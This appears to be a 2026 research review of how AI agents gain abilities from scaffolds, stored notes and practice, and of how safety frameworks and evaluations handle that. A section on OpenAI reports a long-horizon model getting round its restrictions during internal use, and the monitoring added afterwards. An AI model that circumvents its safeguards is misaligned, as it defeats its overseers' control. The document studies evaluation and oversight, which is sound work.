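*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models on questions that require searching the web, reading files and combining the results. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56% of the harder questions correctly with a simple loop, and 84% with a scaffold that divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater.

Those figures leave out attempts affected by a software fault. Counting those attempts as failures shrinks the gap between Opus 4.7's best and worst scaffolds from 28 points to 14. GPT-5.5's gap was six points on the same questions.

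Before collecting the data, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. That was true of the Claude models on the easier questions, once the affected attempts were left out. On the harder questions, Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three Claude models, had the largest gap.

Planning may not explain the difference. The simple loop gave the model a web browser to operate, while the other two scaffolds gave it a search tool and a text editor. Starace also switched off the models' private reasoning, so a separate planning stage may have done work that Opus 4.7 would normally do itself. More structure did not always help, and Haiku 4.5, the weakest Claude model, did worst on the easier questions with a scaffold that wrote a complete plan first, answering only 22.6% of them.

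*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) compared scaffolds each written for a single benchmark with a general-purpose scaffold. The specialised scaffolds did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on reproducing scientific results and 11 of 12 on fixing software. On web tasks, Claude models did better with one scaffold and OpenAI's models with another.

The choice of scaffold can therefore change which model seems best. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similarly the same models ranked under different scaffolds, on a scale where 1 means full agreement. The estimate was 0.85 for the benchmark on reproducing scientific results but only 0.15 for one on using websites. The second estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from almost zero to 0.58.

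### When scaffolds matter and whether newer models need them less

A scaffold matters most when it deprives the model of something it needs. In 34 of Qwen3.8-27B's attempts with OpenCode, the model's response reached the length limit and the scaffold did not let it continue, and 33 of those attempts failed. The scaffold that deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move in ARC-AGI-3 had a similar fault. GPT-6 Astra's results on the same games showed that such faults can hold back even a strong model.

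Evaluators can find many of these faults by reading transcripts. Kapoor and colleagues found that, on three benchmarks, agents had encountered an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file in about 40% of failed tasks.

Poor connections between a scaffold and a benchmark can also make scaffolds look more different than they are. Liu and Han cite a comparison in which five scaffolds using the same model differed by 27.4 points. One of them scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one.

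Other scaffolds make up for a skill the model lacks, but newer models often have that skill. The SWE-agent team also built a minimal scaffold, mini-SWE-agent. According to its documentation, more capable models no longer need most of the special tools used in 2024. SWE-bench now uses mini-SWE-agent to compare models.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, gives the range of published SWE-bench scores for several models.

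| Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Ratio of the odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 38.8% | 2.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% | 53.6% | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 | 73.2% | 77.6% | 1.3 |

The last column, calculated from the scores, helps check whether the gap narrowed only because the newer models were closer to 100%. The best scaffold roughly doubled the odds of success for the older models but raised them by only about a quarter for the newer ones. However, the newest row combines two models and includes only three scaffolds, and the scores come from different teams.

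Pimpale and colleagues forecast that by January 2026 the best models would solve 54% of SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold and 87% with the best scaffolds. Opus 4.5, released two months before that date, solved 76.8% with mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold, and 77.6% with the richest scaffold in the survey's comparison. Developers' own scores for Claude and Gemini models were two to four points above the best results from public scaffolds. The survey attributes this difference to better scaffolds, although scores can vary by as much between reruns.

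Direct tests support the same conclusion. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo solved over 40% fewer tasks without the editing command. When Liu and Han removed the editing tools from Claude Code, the number of tasks Claude Opus 5 solved, out of 45, changed by at most one. The same happened when they removed the command line instead, or used a version of Claude Code from a year earlier.

Training is a likely reason, because developers can train a model to work well with the tools it will use, which can also make it more dependent on them. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on records from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when researchers moved them to another. A model may therefore do well with its developer's scaffold and poorly with the evaluator's, even if neither scaffold is better in general.

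The evidence that newer models need less help comes mostly from coding, which they have been trained on heavily. They may be much less familiar with a robot arm or a company's own software. Lou and colleagues' robot, for example, improved a lot with a better scaffold, although its model was recent. Scaffolds may therefore still matter a good deal for unfamiliar interfaces, where an agent would also have the most to learn from practice.

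### Scaffold changes and practice under one budget

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared both kinds of gain, using a model with 32 billion parameters and puzzles from a computer security competition for high school students. With its original scaffold, the agent solved 58% of 36 test puzzles on a single attempt. The researchers then tried five ways to improve the agent without help from people or a stronger model.

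| Method | What the agent kept | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| More independent attempts | Nothing | Clear gain that shrank with each extra attempt |
| Longer attempts | The record of the current attempt | Clear gain, but the agent sometimes repeated the same command |
| Revising the prompt after each failure | Advice for that puzzle | Largest gain |
| Training on its own successes | Changed weights | Better results on new puzzles, but less varied answers after too much training |
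| Revising its own workflow | A changed scaffold | Better success on a single attempt, with uneven progress |

With eight hours of computing on one advanced graphics processor, costing less than $36, the best method improved the success rate by more than 40% relative to the original. That would raise the rate from 58% to at least 81%. The first two methods need only a more generous scaffold. In the other three, the agent uses the results of earlier attempts, so they are forms of practice.

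Part of the 40% came from having more attempts, because the original figure was measured with only one. It is fairer to compare revising the prompt with making the same number of independent attempts. Revision did better, though it required one extra request to the model each time. Ordinary pass@k scores assume independent attempts, so they would not reflect that advantage.

Training the agent on records of only 33 puzzles it had solved in a separate development set also improved its results on the test puzzles. Revising the prompt gave a larger gain within the budget, but the advice applied to one puzzle at a time, while the changed weights and workflows could help with puzzles the agent had never seen.

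These results depend on conditions that many real tasks lack. The agent knew for certain when it had solved a puzzle, and it could restart from the same position after a failure. An agent that gets only one chance has to improve beforehand, which Wei and colleagues found generally takes more computing. They tested only one fairly small model, and 36 puzzles are too few to rank the methods precisely.

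When an agent revises its own workflow, gains from practice are also harder to distinguish from gains from a new scaffold, because the practice produces the scaffold. An evaluator can usually still tell them apart by giving the finished scaffold to a fresh copy of the model. If the copy does well immediately, it does not need to repeat the practice, although someone or something had to do that work first.

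| | Scaffold gains | Practice gains |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | Usually developers, users or evaluators; sometimes an agent that rewrites its own scaffold | The agent, often with people or software judging its attempts |
| When the gain appears | On the first attempt with the new scaffold, which someone may write long after release | After repeated attempts with feedback, from a handful to many thousands |
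| Whether it transfers | Often to other tasks with the same tools; unreliably to other models | Through copied notes or weights to other agents with the same interface; less reliably to a different interface |
| Whether an evaluator can reproduce it before release | Usually, if the scaffold already exists and there is time for repeated runs | Only with access to the interface, reliable feedback and enough attempts |

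## Observations of AI systems in extended use

Few experiments last as long as ordinary use. The longest series in Li and colleagues' text games was ten episodes, whereas one Claude model spent more than two months and 230,000 reasoning steps on a single playthrough of the game Pokémon Red. Agents in use also deal with real websites, customers and company software, and with tasks that nobody designed as tests. If some abilities appear only after long practice, they should show up in extended use.

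The drawback of observing an agent over months of use is that much else changes in that time. Developers switch to a new model, rewrite the scaffold or add a tool, and users find out what the agent is good for. If an agent does better in December than in June, it may have learned something, but its developers and users may also have learned how to get better results from it.

### Claude's attempts at Pokémon Red

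David Hershey of Anthropic runs a public stream of Claude models playing Pokémon Red, a role-playing game in which the player explores a map, solves puzzles and wins battles. The models see screenshots and press buttons. Their weights are fixed and their context covers only recent play, so they have to write notes about anything they will need later. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* compares this to a person who cannot form new memories and has to rely on written notes.

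Early models handled their notes badly. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* reports that one deleted all its notes on a cave because it wrongly concluded that it had already got through. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon*, a 2026 post edited by Julian Bradshaw, describes later models doing better.

| Model | How far it got | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Sonnet 4.5 | About a third of the way, in 2025 | A criminal gang's hideout and a gym, for months |
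| Opus 4.5 | Victory Road, the last dungeon, after about 200,000 steps | A mansion, for 112,000 steps |
| Opus 4.6 | Victory Road after about 30,000 steps | The boulder puzzles there, for months |
| Opus 4.7 | The end of the game, in May 2026 | None that stopped it for long |

Some of Opus 4.5's progress seems to come more from repeated attempts than from learning. It spent just over 50,000 steps in an office building looking for a key that lay on the floor, more than it had needed for the whole game before that. Then, on one visit, it picked the key up for no obvious reason. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow up* attributes the model's progress to persistence, since a person with the same weaknesses would have given up.

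At the gym, Opus 4.5 walked in circles for about 8,000 steps without finding the tree it had to cut down. It then spent more than 13,000 steps elsewhere and found the tree almost immediately when it returned. It could already recognise such trees before it left, but tended to overlook them when searching for something else.

Notes did help with things the model had already worked out. Opus 4.5 could usually follow a route again once it had written it down, and it quickly went back for an important item it had passed much earlier. One viewer of the stream recalled that Opus 4.6 wrote down what the switches in the boulder puzzles looked like. The note helped with later puzzles until the model deleted it while tidying its memory. Another viewer reported that Opus 4.7 used its notes to solve the same boulder puzzles efficiently several times.

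Replacing the model had a much larger effect. Opus 4.6 restarted the game and reached Victory Road in less than a sixth of the steps. Opus 4.7 then finished the game, largely because it could see the switches its predecessors had missed or dismissed as decoration.

Hershey also changed the scaffold for Opus 4.7. The model could now enlarge part of the screen, save screenshots and enter longer sequences of button presses in one step. It could see the switches without enlarging them, and Bradshaw doubts that the saved screenshots were decisive. But the longer sequences make its step count hard to compare with those of older models, and nobody has run those models with the new scaffold.

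All the models had also learned about the game in training, including its broad plot and the locations of some items, but apparently not how to solve individual puzzles.

### Gemini's runs and a scaffold that kept changing

In March 2025, Joel Zhang, an independent developer, began streaming Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro playing Pokémon Blue. At first the model had great difficulty reading the screen, so Zhang's scaffold translated information from the game's memory into text. When Zhang removed the images for part of the game, the model did about as well as before.

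*A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) reports that the agent kept its recent actions, a summary written every 100 turns, and a map of the places it had explored. Every 25 turns, a second copy of Gemini criticised its play. Two more copies planned routes and solved boulder puzzles.

Gemini finished the game in 813 hours on its first run and 406.5 hours on its second, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model. Lessons from the first run carried over to the second mainly through the scaffold, which Zhang had repeatedly changed during the first run to get the agent past difficulties. The second run had the finished scaffold from the start and also used a newer preview of the model, so the shorter time may not be a practice effect.

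In later games, Zhang let the agent write more of its own scaffold. *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent prepared for the final battles of Pokémon Yellow Legacy, a harder version of Pokémon Yellow, where it had to beat five opponents in a row. The agent repeatedly rewrote its battle instructions over more than 20,000 turns. It beat the last opponent after about twenty attempts, having reached that opponent only four times.

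This is the closest any event in these public runs comes to an ability that appeared after practice. But the agent made so many attempts that the win could also have been luck. Ruling that out would have required sending the agent back into the same battles with its original instructions.

The programs and notes the agent stored could also hold it back. In the same game, it wrote a program to help pick a destination from a menu, and a note to trust the program's output. It then called the program in the wrong format, so the program never ran, and repeated the same command 842 times. The agent was stuck for three and a half hours trying to select a destination that was not on the menu.

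Karten and colleagues later tested this kind of self-revision more systematically. While the agent played, a copy of the model regularly reviewed its recent actions and edited its instructions, programs and notes. In Pokémon Emerald, the self-revising agent running Gemini 3.1 Pro reached all the milestones up to the third gym at a median cost of $130. With a plain scaffold, the same model reached 98% of them for $215. Practice therefore made the agent cheaper to run but barely increased its progress. The much weaker Flash-Lite model reached 20% of the milestones with the plain scaffold and only 3–13% when it revised its own scaffold.

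With Gemini 3.1 Pro, agents that started with everything a previous agent had written did about as well as agents that started with nothing, reaching 96–100% of the milestones for $110–140. Changing the model had a larger effect in another game, Pokémon Crystal, where Gemini 3 Pro reached the early milestones in about half as many turns as Gemini 2.5 Pro with the same scaffold.

### Anthropic's shop

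In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put a Claude model in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model chose and priced the stock and dealt with customers, while people filled the fridge. Willison writes in *Project Vend* that the agent could search the web, keep notes and talk to customers through Anthropic's chat system.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a shop run by an AI agent that lost money at first. Employees talked the agent into discounts, and it sold metal cubes at a substantial loss. By December, loss-making weeks had become rare and the business had expanded to New York and London.

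By then, however, Anthropic had replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The agent had also gained software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser, and an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. One of the most effective changes, according to Anthropic, was a rule that made the agent research prices and delivery times before answering a request. People wrote that rule after seeing what had gone wrong. As in Zhang's first Pokémon run, much of the learning took place outside the agent.

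The agent's later results came partly from an easier job, because its customers, Anthropic's employees, had grown tired of pressing it for discounts. When Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters try the shop, the reporters found new ways to get things for free.

A simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. After Anthropic gave the shopkeeper a manager, another Claude agent, the number of discounts fell by about 80%. But the manager also tripled refunds and doubled store credit, and it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects that the shop began to make money despite the manager.

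Anthropic does not report testing the shopkeeper without its notes, so it is unknown how much they contributed. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the experiment has since led to AI-run stores and cafés. This shows growing confidence in such agents but does not measure what any of them learned.

### Behaviour that OpenAI's tests had missed

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model designed to work by itself for very long periods. During limited internal use, it behaved in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. It sometimes got round its restrictions, in one case after about an hour, where earlier models had given up.

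OpenAI paused access to the model. It built new evaluations from the incidents, trained the model to keep following instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews a whole session instead of judging each action separately. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the first several weeks.

This is direct evidence that tests can miss behaviour that appears in long runs. It does not show that the model gained an ability through practice, because a longer run also gives an agent more attempts. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance each minute of finding a way past a restriction and learns nothing from its failures. Its chance of succeeding is about 10% in a five-minute test and about 70% in an hour.

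The model may also have learned from failed attempts within a session, since it could still refer to them. OpenAI gives no comparison that would distinguish such learning from persistence. It reports that its models became worse at remembering instructions as sessions grew longer, so some of the change in behaviour came from forgetting.

### Deployed agents with and without their memory

The code-hosting platform GitHub (2026) ran A/B tests of its Copilot agents in developers' everyday work, comparing versions with and without a stored memory of earlier experience. Developers accepted 90% of the code changes proposed by the coding agent with memory and 83% of those proposed by the one without it. For an agent that reviews code, 77% of feedback was positive with memory and 75% without. Both differences were highly statistically significant.

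GitHub Copilot's agents save facts about a code project, such as that three files must always show the same version number. Each fact comes with references to the relevant lines of code, which an agent is supposed to check before relying on the fact. When GitHub opened the feature to paying customers, it explained that Copilot's different agents share these memories, which expire after 28 days. An agent that uses a memory can save it again to keep it longer.

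This A/B test ran both versions over the same period, so a new model or a change in what users ask for should have affected both equally. That avoids the main problem with the Pokémon runs and the shop. The coding agent's gain also matters in practice, because rejected changes fell by about two-fifths, from 17% to 10%.

The result is weaker evidence that practice created new abilities. A project's owner could have written down the version-number rule beforehand, so the memory partly makes up for missing documentation. The agents also collect facts by reading experienced developers' code, which is not practice in the sense of repeated attempts with feedback. GitHub did not publish how the difference changed as memories accumulated, so evaluators have no learning curve to extrapolate.

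IBM has tested its deployed assistant, CUGA, on benchmarks rather than customers' work. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) had the agent write short lessons from its runs on training tasks and combine them into guidelines. With the model GLM-5.3-Flash, the agent then completed 93.2% of 168 new tasks in simulated apps, compared with 87.8% without the guidelines. The researchers ran each version twice, and both runs with the guidelines beat both runs without them. With GPT-4.1, the gain was only 1.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

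An earlier test of CUGA showed no significant effect. Jayaram and colleagues later discovered that a software fault had kept the agent from saving anything new. Someone who relied on that test would have mistaken its result for evidence that practice did not help.

In related tests with another scaffold, the guidelines mostly helped with tasks that an agent could nearly do already. With them, DeepSeek-V3.2 completed every version of 93.8% of medium-difficulty tasks, up from 62.5%. The weaker gpt-oss-120b did so for only 9.5% of hard tasks, up from 4.8%. Jayaram and colleagues advise companies to expect memory to turn near misses into successes, not to make an agent capable of tasks far beyond it.

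### Weighing practice against the other explanations

Suppose an agent succeeds at 20% of its tasks on release and 70% six months later, after gaining a new model, a new scaffold and a store of notes. An evaluator could measure the effect of the notes in two ways. Giving them to the original version might raise its score from 20% to 30%, a gain of ten percentage points. Removing them from the current version might lower its score from 70% to 45%, a loss of 25 points. The two results can differ because a better model may make better use of the same notes.

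Neither comparison exists for Claude's or Gemini's public Pokémon runs, or for the shop. Some researchers have begun to build such controls into simulations of long use. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) replaces an agent's model after a set number of sessions and compares the result with a matching run that keeps the original model.

Because the public runs lacked such controls, they are only weak evidence that long practice gives agents new abilities, though they are good evidence that agents can reuse routes and puzzle solutions they have written down. The largest improvements coincided with new models or new scaffolds, and persistence could explain several of the others. GitHub's test is much stronger evidence that stored experience improves a deployed agent's work, though the improvement was moderate and on tasks the agent could usually do already.

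These cases are also poor evidence that abilities rarely appear late. Developers tend to step in when an agent gets stuck, and a new model often comes out before anyone can see what the old one would have learned. Opus 4.5 had been in Victory Road for about two weeks when its successor came out and the game was restarted.

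## How evaluation rules and test designs deal with later practice

Developers decide whether to release a model before its users have spent months with it. They can allow for later improvement by eliciting the best performance they can, leaving a margin below any dangerous level, or testing again after release. AI companies have safety frameworks that describe what they test for and which safeguards they will apply. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, notes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that such frameworks have served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU. Gaps in these frameworks may therefore carry over into law.

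### Company frameworks

The elicitation rules in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) are meant to make evaluations approximate everything that a malicious user could get out of a model. Testers use the most capable settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, testers should also train the model further, since outsiders could do the same. This further training is the closest the rules come to practice, but it doesn't cover what an agent with fixed weights learns by using a tool.

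OpenAI treats the result of any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use, because scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving. An agent that improves through practice with the same scaffold would also exceed that bound. OpenAI says it takes this uncertainty into account, but it gives no method for estimating how far a model might exceed the bound.

OpenAI's framework requires a new assessment when the company significantly changes how people can use an existing model, for example by allowing further training or adding a major feature. Giving an agent a permanent memory might count, but the notes it then collected over six months probably would not, because OpenAI would have changed nothing. OpenAI also promises to reassess its evaluations "as needed" when elicitation techniques change, which leaves the timing to its own judgement.

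Repeating an assessment can change the result. OpenAI at first thought that its model Astra might reach Critical, the framework's highest level for cybersecurity. In September 2026, after additional evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached that level. With the right tools and access, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. The new rating rested on more evidence, so it doesn't show that Astra had learned anything in the meantime. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) had reported in August that the company was revising the framework.

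The original 2023 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* mentioned using 1% of computing for elicitation and leaving a sixfold buffer between current models and a dangerous threshold. In 2024, Anthropic replaced these numerical rules with more general requirements to match the effort it expected from adversaries and to estimate informally how further research would affect the results. It explained that specific methods go out of date and that the science of evaluation was not yet advanced enough to determine how large a buffer should be. A later version of the policy allowed the company to release a model under its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

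Even the sixfold buffer might not have been enough. AISI cites five- to twentyfold gains from elicitation. If the figures are comparable, the buffer would cover only the low end of that range, and practice might add to those gains.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has no specific rule on elicitation. Anthropic commits to putting "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, and to publishing a Risk Report on all its publicly available models every three to six months. Each report must include evaluation results, so Anthropic looks again at models it has already released, but it does not promise to rerun old tests with agents that have since practised.

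Between Risk Reports, Anthropic publishes an extra analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model. It does the same within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. A public model that improved through use would not trigger the release rule, because Anthropic would already have released it. Anthropic would normally cover the improvement in the next Risk Report.

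Neither company's evaluation rules require an agent to practise with a new tool before testers record its score.

### Laws and guidance based on them

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires developers to disclose how they manage risk, according to CIO Dive. Disclosure can help outsiders see whether a developer accounts for practice, but disclosure alone does not require the developer to do so. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, dealt more directly with changes after release. Wei and colleagues note that it explicitly covered models that someone had trained further, up to a set amount of computation.

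Developers can use the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they meet their obligations under the EU AI Act. A template for safety frameworks based on the Code (METR, 2025) includes state-of-the-art elicitation, open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, and safety margins. Developers following the template would also define points during development and deployment at which they run lighter or fuller evaluations. An earlier version (METR, 2025) has sections on monitoring after release and on updating the report about a model. Such a framework could easily accommodate practice if evaluators regarded it as part of state-of-the-art elicitation.

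OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to comply with the California law and the EU Code, repeats that one-time elicitation gives a lower bound on a model's capabilities. It also describes a safety margin, under which OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out.

OpenAI also records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk might no longer hold, and long practice could be one of them. For example, a developer might write that its conclusion applies to agents that start each session with no notes, or to agents with up to twenty episodes of experience. Anyone who later gave the agent a larger memory would then know that the original test did not cover that change.

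### What evaluators have tested

Wei and colleagues compared how earlier studies tested models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The British and American AI safety institutes allowed OpenAI's o1 ten attempts per task, with up to 100 rounds of interaction in each. OpenAI allowed o3 and o4-mini twelve attempts, and Anthropic allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet thirty. None of these evaluations let the model revise its prompt after a failure, train on its own successes or improve its workflow. The models therefore had several opportunities to succeed by luck but could not carry lessons from one attempt to the next.

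These evaluations date from 2024 and 2025, and developers may have changed their methods since. But they show that an evaluator can put considerable effort into elicitation and still leave out practice.

AISI's protocol for elicitation experiments would help in designing a test of practice. It requires researchers to set a suitable baseline, decide what kind of analysis they will do, and run a small pilot study. They also have to keep answers out of the material the model learns from. This matters even more when an agent practises, because it can save the answer to a task and repeat it later. The agent should therefore practise on some tasks and be tested on others.

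AISI also asks researchers to report both positive and negative results, and to find and fix obvious failures. For example, a pilot study might show that the agent's notes were never saved, the fault that spoiled IBM's earlier test of its assistant.

### A test that includes practice

An evaluator could first fix the interface, the model, the scaffold and the feedback the agent receives. The agent would then work through many episodes under several conditions.

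| Condition | What the agent has | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | Nothing from earlier episodes | How well it does without practice |
| Carry-over | Everything it chose to save | The total gain from practice, compared with the reset condition |
| Documentation only | A full manual, but nothing from earlier episodes | How much of the gain somebody could have written down beforehand |
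| Larger budget | Nothing from earlier episodes, but as much computing as the carry-over agent uses | Whether extra computing explains the gain |
| New interface | Its saved experience and a different set of commands | Whether the gain transfers, compared with a fresh agent on the same commands |

Each condition needs several separate series, because memory can make repeated runs differ more, as Ye and colleagues found with web tasks.

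Testing an agent partway through its practice could teach it something and change the rest of the series. This is hard to avoid with people, but an evaluator can copy an AI agent's notes after five, ten and twenty episodes, give each copy to a fresh agent and test that agent on new tasks. The evaluator then discards what the fresh agent learned during the test, and the original agent continues practising unaffected.

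The larger budget matters because reading and writing notes uses computing that the agent could have spent on the task. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, September 2026), a review of how researchers evaluate agents' tools and skills, describes a study by Hajimiri and colleagues that checked for this. When they gave an ordinary web agent 15 steps per task instead of 10 and removed clutter from its view of each page, the advantage of agents with added skills often disappeared. The budgets matched only approximately, and removing the clutter may have helped too. Even so, without this condition an evaluator might have credited the skills with the whole gain.

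Tasks should also allow as much practice as a real user or attacker could get. In some environments, the effects of earlier actions persist, so an agent cannot simply start again. A login page, for example, may lock an account after several failed passwords. But Wei and colleagues point out that attackers can gather information about a target, build a copy and practise on that. An evaluator who allowed only one attempt at the real system, with no rehearsal, could underestimate the risk.

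### Isolating the effect of an acquired skill

The comparison between carry-over and reset shows what happens when an agent has access to its experience, but not whether any particular note or saved program caused the improvement. A list of skill titles can change how an agent behaves even if it never opens the skills. Zhang gives the hypothetical case of a library whose descriptions improve performance on every task, while opening the full instructions adds nothing.

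Zhang shows that comparing only the runs in which the agent opened a skill with runs of the same tasks without the library can be misleading. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time and a skill has no effect. By coincidence or habit, the agent opens the skill only in runs that are going to succeed. Those runs have a success rate of 100%, compared with 50% in independent runs without the library, so the skill appears to add 50 percentage points.

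To isolate the effect of a skill, an evaluator has to stop the agent just before it opens the skill, then continue from that point in two ways, once with the skill and once without. Both branches must have the same list of available skills, the same remaining budget and the same rule for how the agent proceeds afterwards. Repeating this at many moments gives the average effect of opening the skill.

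An evaluator can often restore a computer program's saved state exactly, but with a robot arm someone would have to put every object back in place, and restoring a live website may be impossible. This comparison is also too narrow for most release decisions. If an agent will be released with its whole library switched on, the library's total effect is more relevant. Zhang warns that a good estimate of what each skill does at a particular moment doesn't guarantee that the whole system will do better.

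In SkillsBench, a benchmark that Zhang discusses, skills that people had prepared for the tasks raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 configurations. In the three configurations where agents wrote their own skills, they did worse than with no skills. Writing a skill doesn't necessarily involve repeated practice, so this isn't evidence that practice fails. But the results suggest that a test using only an agent's own notes may miss what the agent could do with good instructions from someone else.

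The size of the library also matters. In another study that Zhang describes, researchers selected 38 combinations of tasks and models in which every supplied skill had helped. When they expanded the library to 202 skills, the success rate fell by 21 percentage points. The typical effect may be smaller, since the researchers chose cases where the small libraries worked well. Still, an evaluator who tests an agent with ten skills cannot assume that it will do as well after collecting two hundred.

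An evaluator may also want to know whether practice made the agent worse at some tasks. Comparing only a few runs of each task can greatly overstate how many got worse. If an agent has a 50% chance of success on each task both before and after practice, and the evaluator runs each task three times before and three times after, about 34% of tasks will appear to have got worse by chance. Adding more tasks does not remove this error. The evaluator needs to run each task more times or report how uncertain each result is.

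### Why five episodes may not be enough

Suppose a developer will add safeguards if an agent can succeed at a task at least 50% of the time. A simple learning curve for its success rate in episode n is

p(n) = c − (c − p₁) e^(−(n − 1)/τ)

Here p₁ is the success rate in the first episode and c is the ceiling it approaches with practice. The constant τ is the number of further episodes the agent needs to cover about 63% of the distance from p₁ to c.

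Two hypothetical agents both start at 10%. Agent A has a ceiling of 70% and a τ of 10 episodes, while Agent B has a ceiling of 40% and a τ of 3.7 episodes.

| Episode | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 15.7% | 17.1% |
| 3 | 20.9% | 22.5% |
| 4 | 25.6% | 26.7% |
| 5 | 29.8% | 29.8% |
| 12 | 50.0% | 38.5% |
| 20 | 61.0% | 39.8% |

In the fifth episode, agent A's success rate is 70% − 60% × e^(−0.4), and agent B's is 40% − 30% × e^(−1.08). Both come to about 30%. Agent A then reaches the threshold at about the twelfth episode, while agent B never does.

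Early results mainly show how steeply a curve rises, which depends on (c − p₁)/τ. At the start, agent A gains about 6 percentage points per episode and agent B about 8, so agent B looks like the better learner. A high ceiling with slow learning can look much like a low ceiling with fast learning until one of the curves begins to flatten. By the fifth episode, agent A has covered only a third of the distance to its ceiling, so the results contain little information about where that ceiling is.

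In a real test, the evaluator also sees only successes and failures, not the underlying percentages. Over the first five episodes, the two curves are never more than 1.7 points apart. Even an evaluator who knew that these were the only two possibilities would need roughly 2,100 separate series of five episodes (more than 10,000 episodes in total) to have an 80% chance of telling them apart at the usual 5% significance level.

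Longer series are far more efficient. With twenty episodes per series, an evaluator looking only at the last episode would need about 42 series, or 840 episodes in total. These calculations assume that every outcome is independent and that all series follow the same curve. Differences between agents' notes would raise the numbers, but longer series would still be more efficient.

If the evaluator has to stop after five episodes, a safety margin can partly make up for the missing information. When OpenAI cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold, it assumes the model has. Applying that practice here would treat both agents as having reached the threshold, which would be right for agent A but needlessly strict for agent B. Agent B's developer might then have a good reason to pay for a longer test.

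The formula also assumes that improvement is fastest at the beginning, so a curve fitted to early results could not have predicted the late, sudden improvement of the model that Sun and colleagues trained on an invented programming language. Evaluators should therefore report how much practice a test included and treat any forecast beyond that amount as a guess that depends on the chosen curve.

### Cost and unknown tools

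Long tests take time and money. Claude Opus 5 cost $3.09 per episode with full records in Li and colleagues' text games. At that rate, the 840 episodes in the example would cost about $2,600, which is little for a large developer. Testing a robot that needs an hour and a human supervisor for each attempt would cost much more. The evaluator would also have to repeat the test for other tools and conditions.

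Evaluators may be shorter of time than of money. Anthropic's original policy required it to complete its evaluations every three months. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it once finished three days late because its teams were still improving the elicitation. Some of its evaluations had also lacked basic techniques, such as choosing the best of several answers, though it thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated the models. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Requiring long practice in every evaluation could make the work rushed again.

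Evaluators don't need to allow the same amount of practice with every tool. OpenAI already divides its evaluations into automated tests, which it runs on every model the framework covers, and "deep dives", which can include laboratory studies and outside experts. Evaluators could include short practice in the automated tests and reserve long practice for cases where a higher success rate would change the decision, such as when an agent controls laboratory equipment.

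Evaluators also have to judge the effort against what an attacker might spend. Wei and colleagues improved an agent considerably with less than $36 of computing. They cite an estimate that ransomware victims pay attackers more than a billion dollars a year, so criminals may find it worthwhile to spend much more on an agent's practice. Attackers may therefore be able to afford practice that is too expensive for a developer's routine testing.

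Nobody can test an agent with an interface that does not exist yet, but a developer could invent interfaces, as Li and colleagues did with the rules of their games, and measure how quickly the agent learns them. This would help most if learning speed on one interface predicted learning speed on another. The experiments so far give little reason to assume that it does, especially between text games and physical machines. Testing several quite different interfaces would at least show how much the agent's learning speed varies.

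AISI also sees elicitation experiments as a way to forecast how capable future models will be without special help. Practice tests might similarly give some warning about the next model as well as the current one. If an agent needs a hundred episodes to master a tool today, its successor may manage on first use, as Physical Intelligence's newer robot model did after training on its predecessors' experience.

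### Relying on monitoring and retesting

Some developers would rather put more of the effort into monitoring a model after release. OpenAI argues for this in its account of a long-running model that behaved in ways its tests had missed. "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior," OpenAI concludes, so a developer should start with limited access, monitor closely and be able to withdraw the model. Real use also exposes a model to the unfamiliar tools, long sessions and odd requests that are hardest to reproduce in a laboratory.

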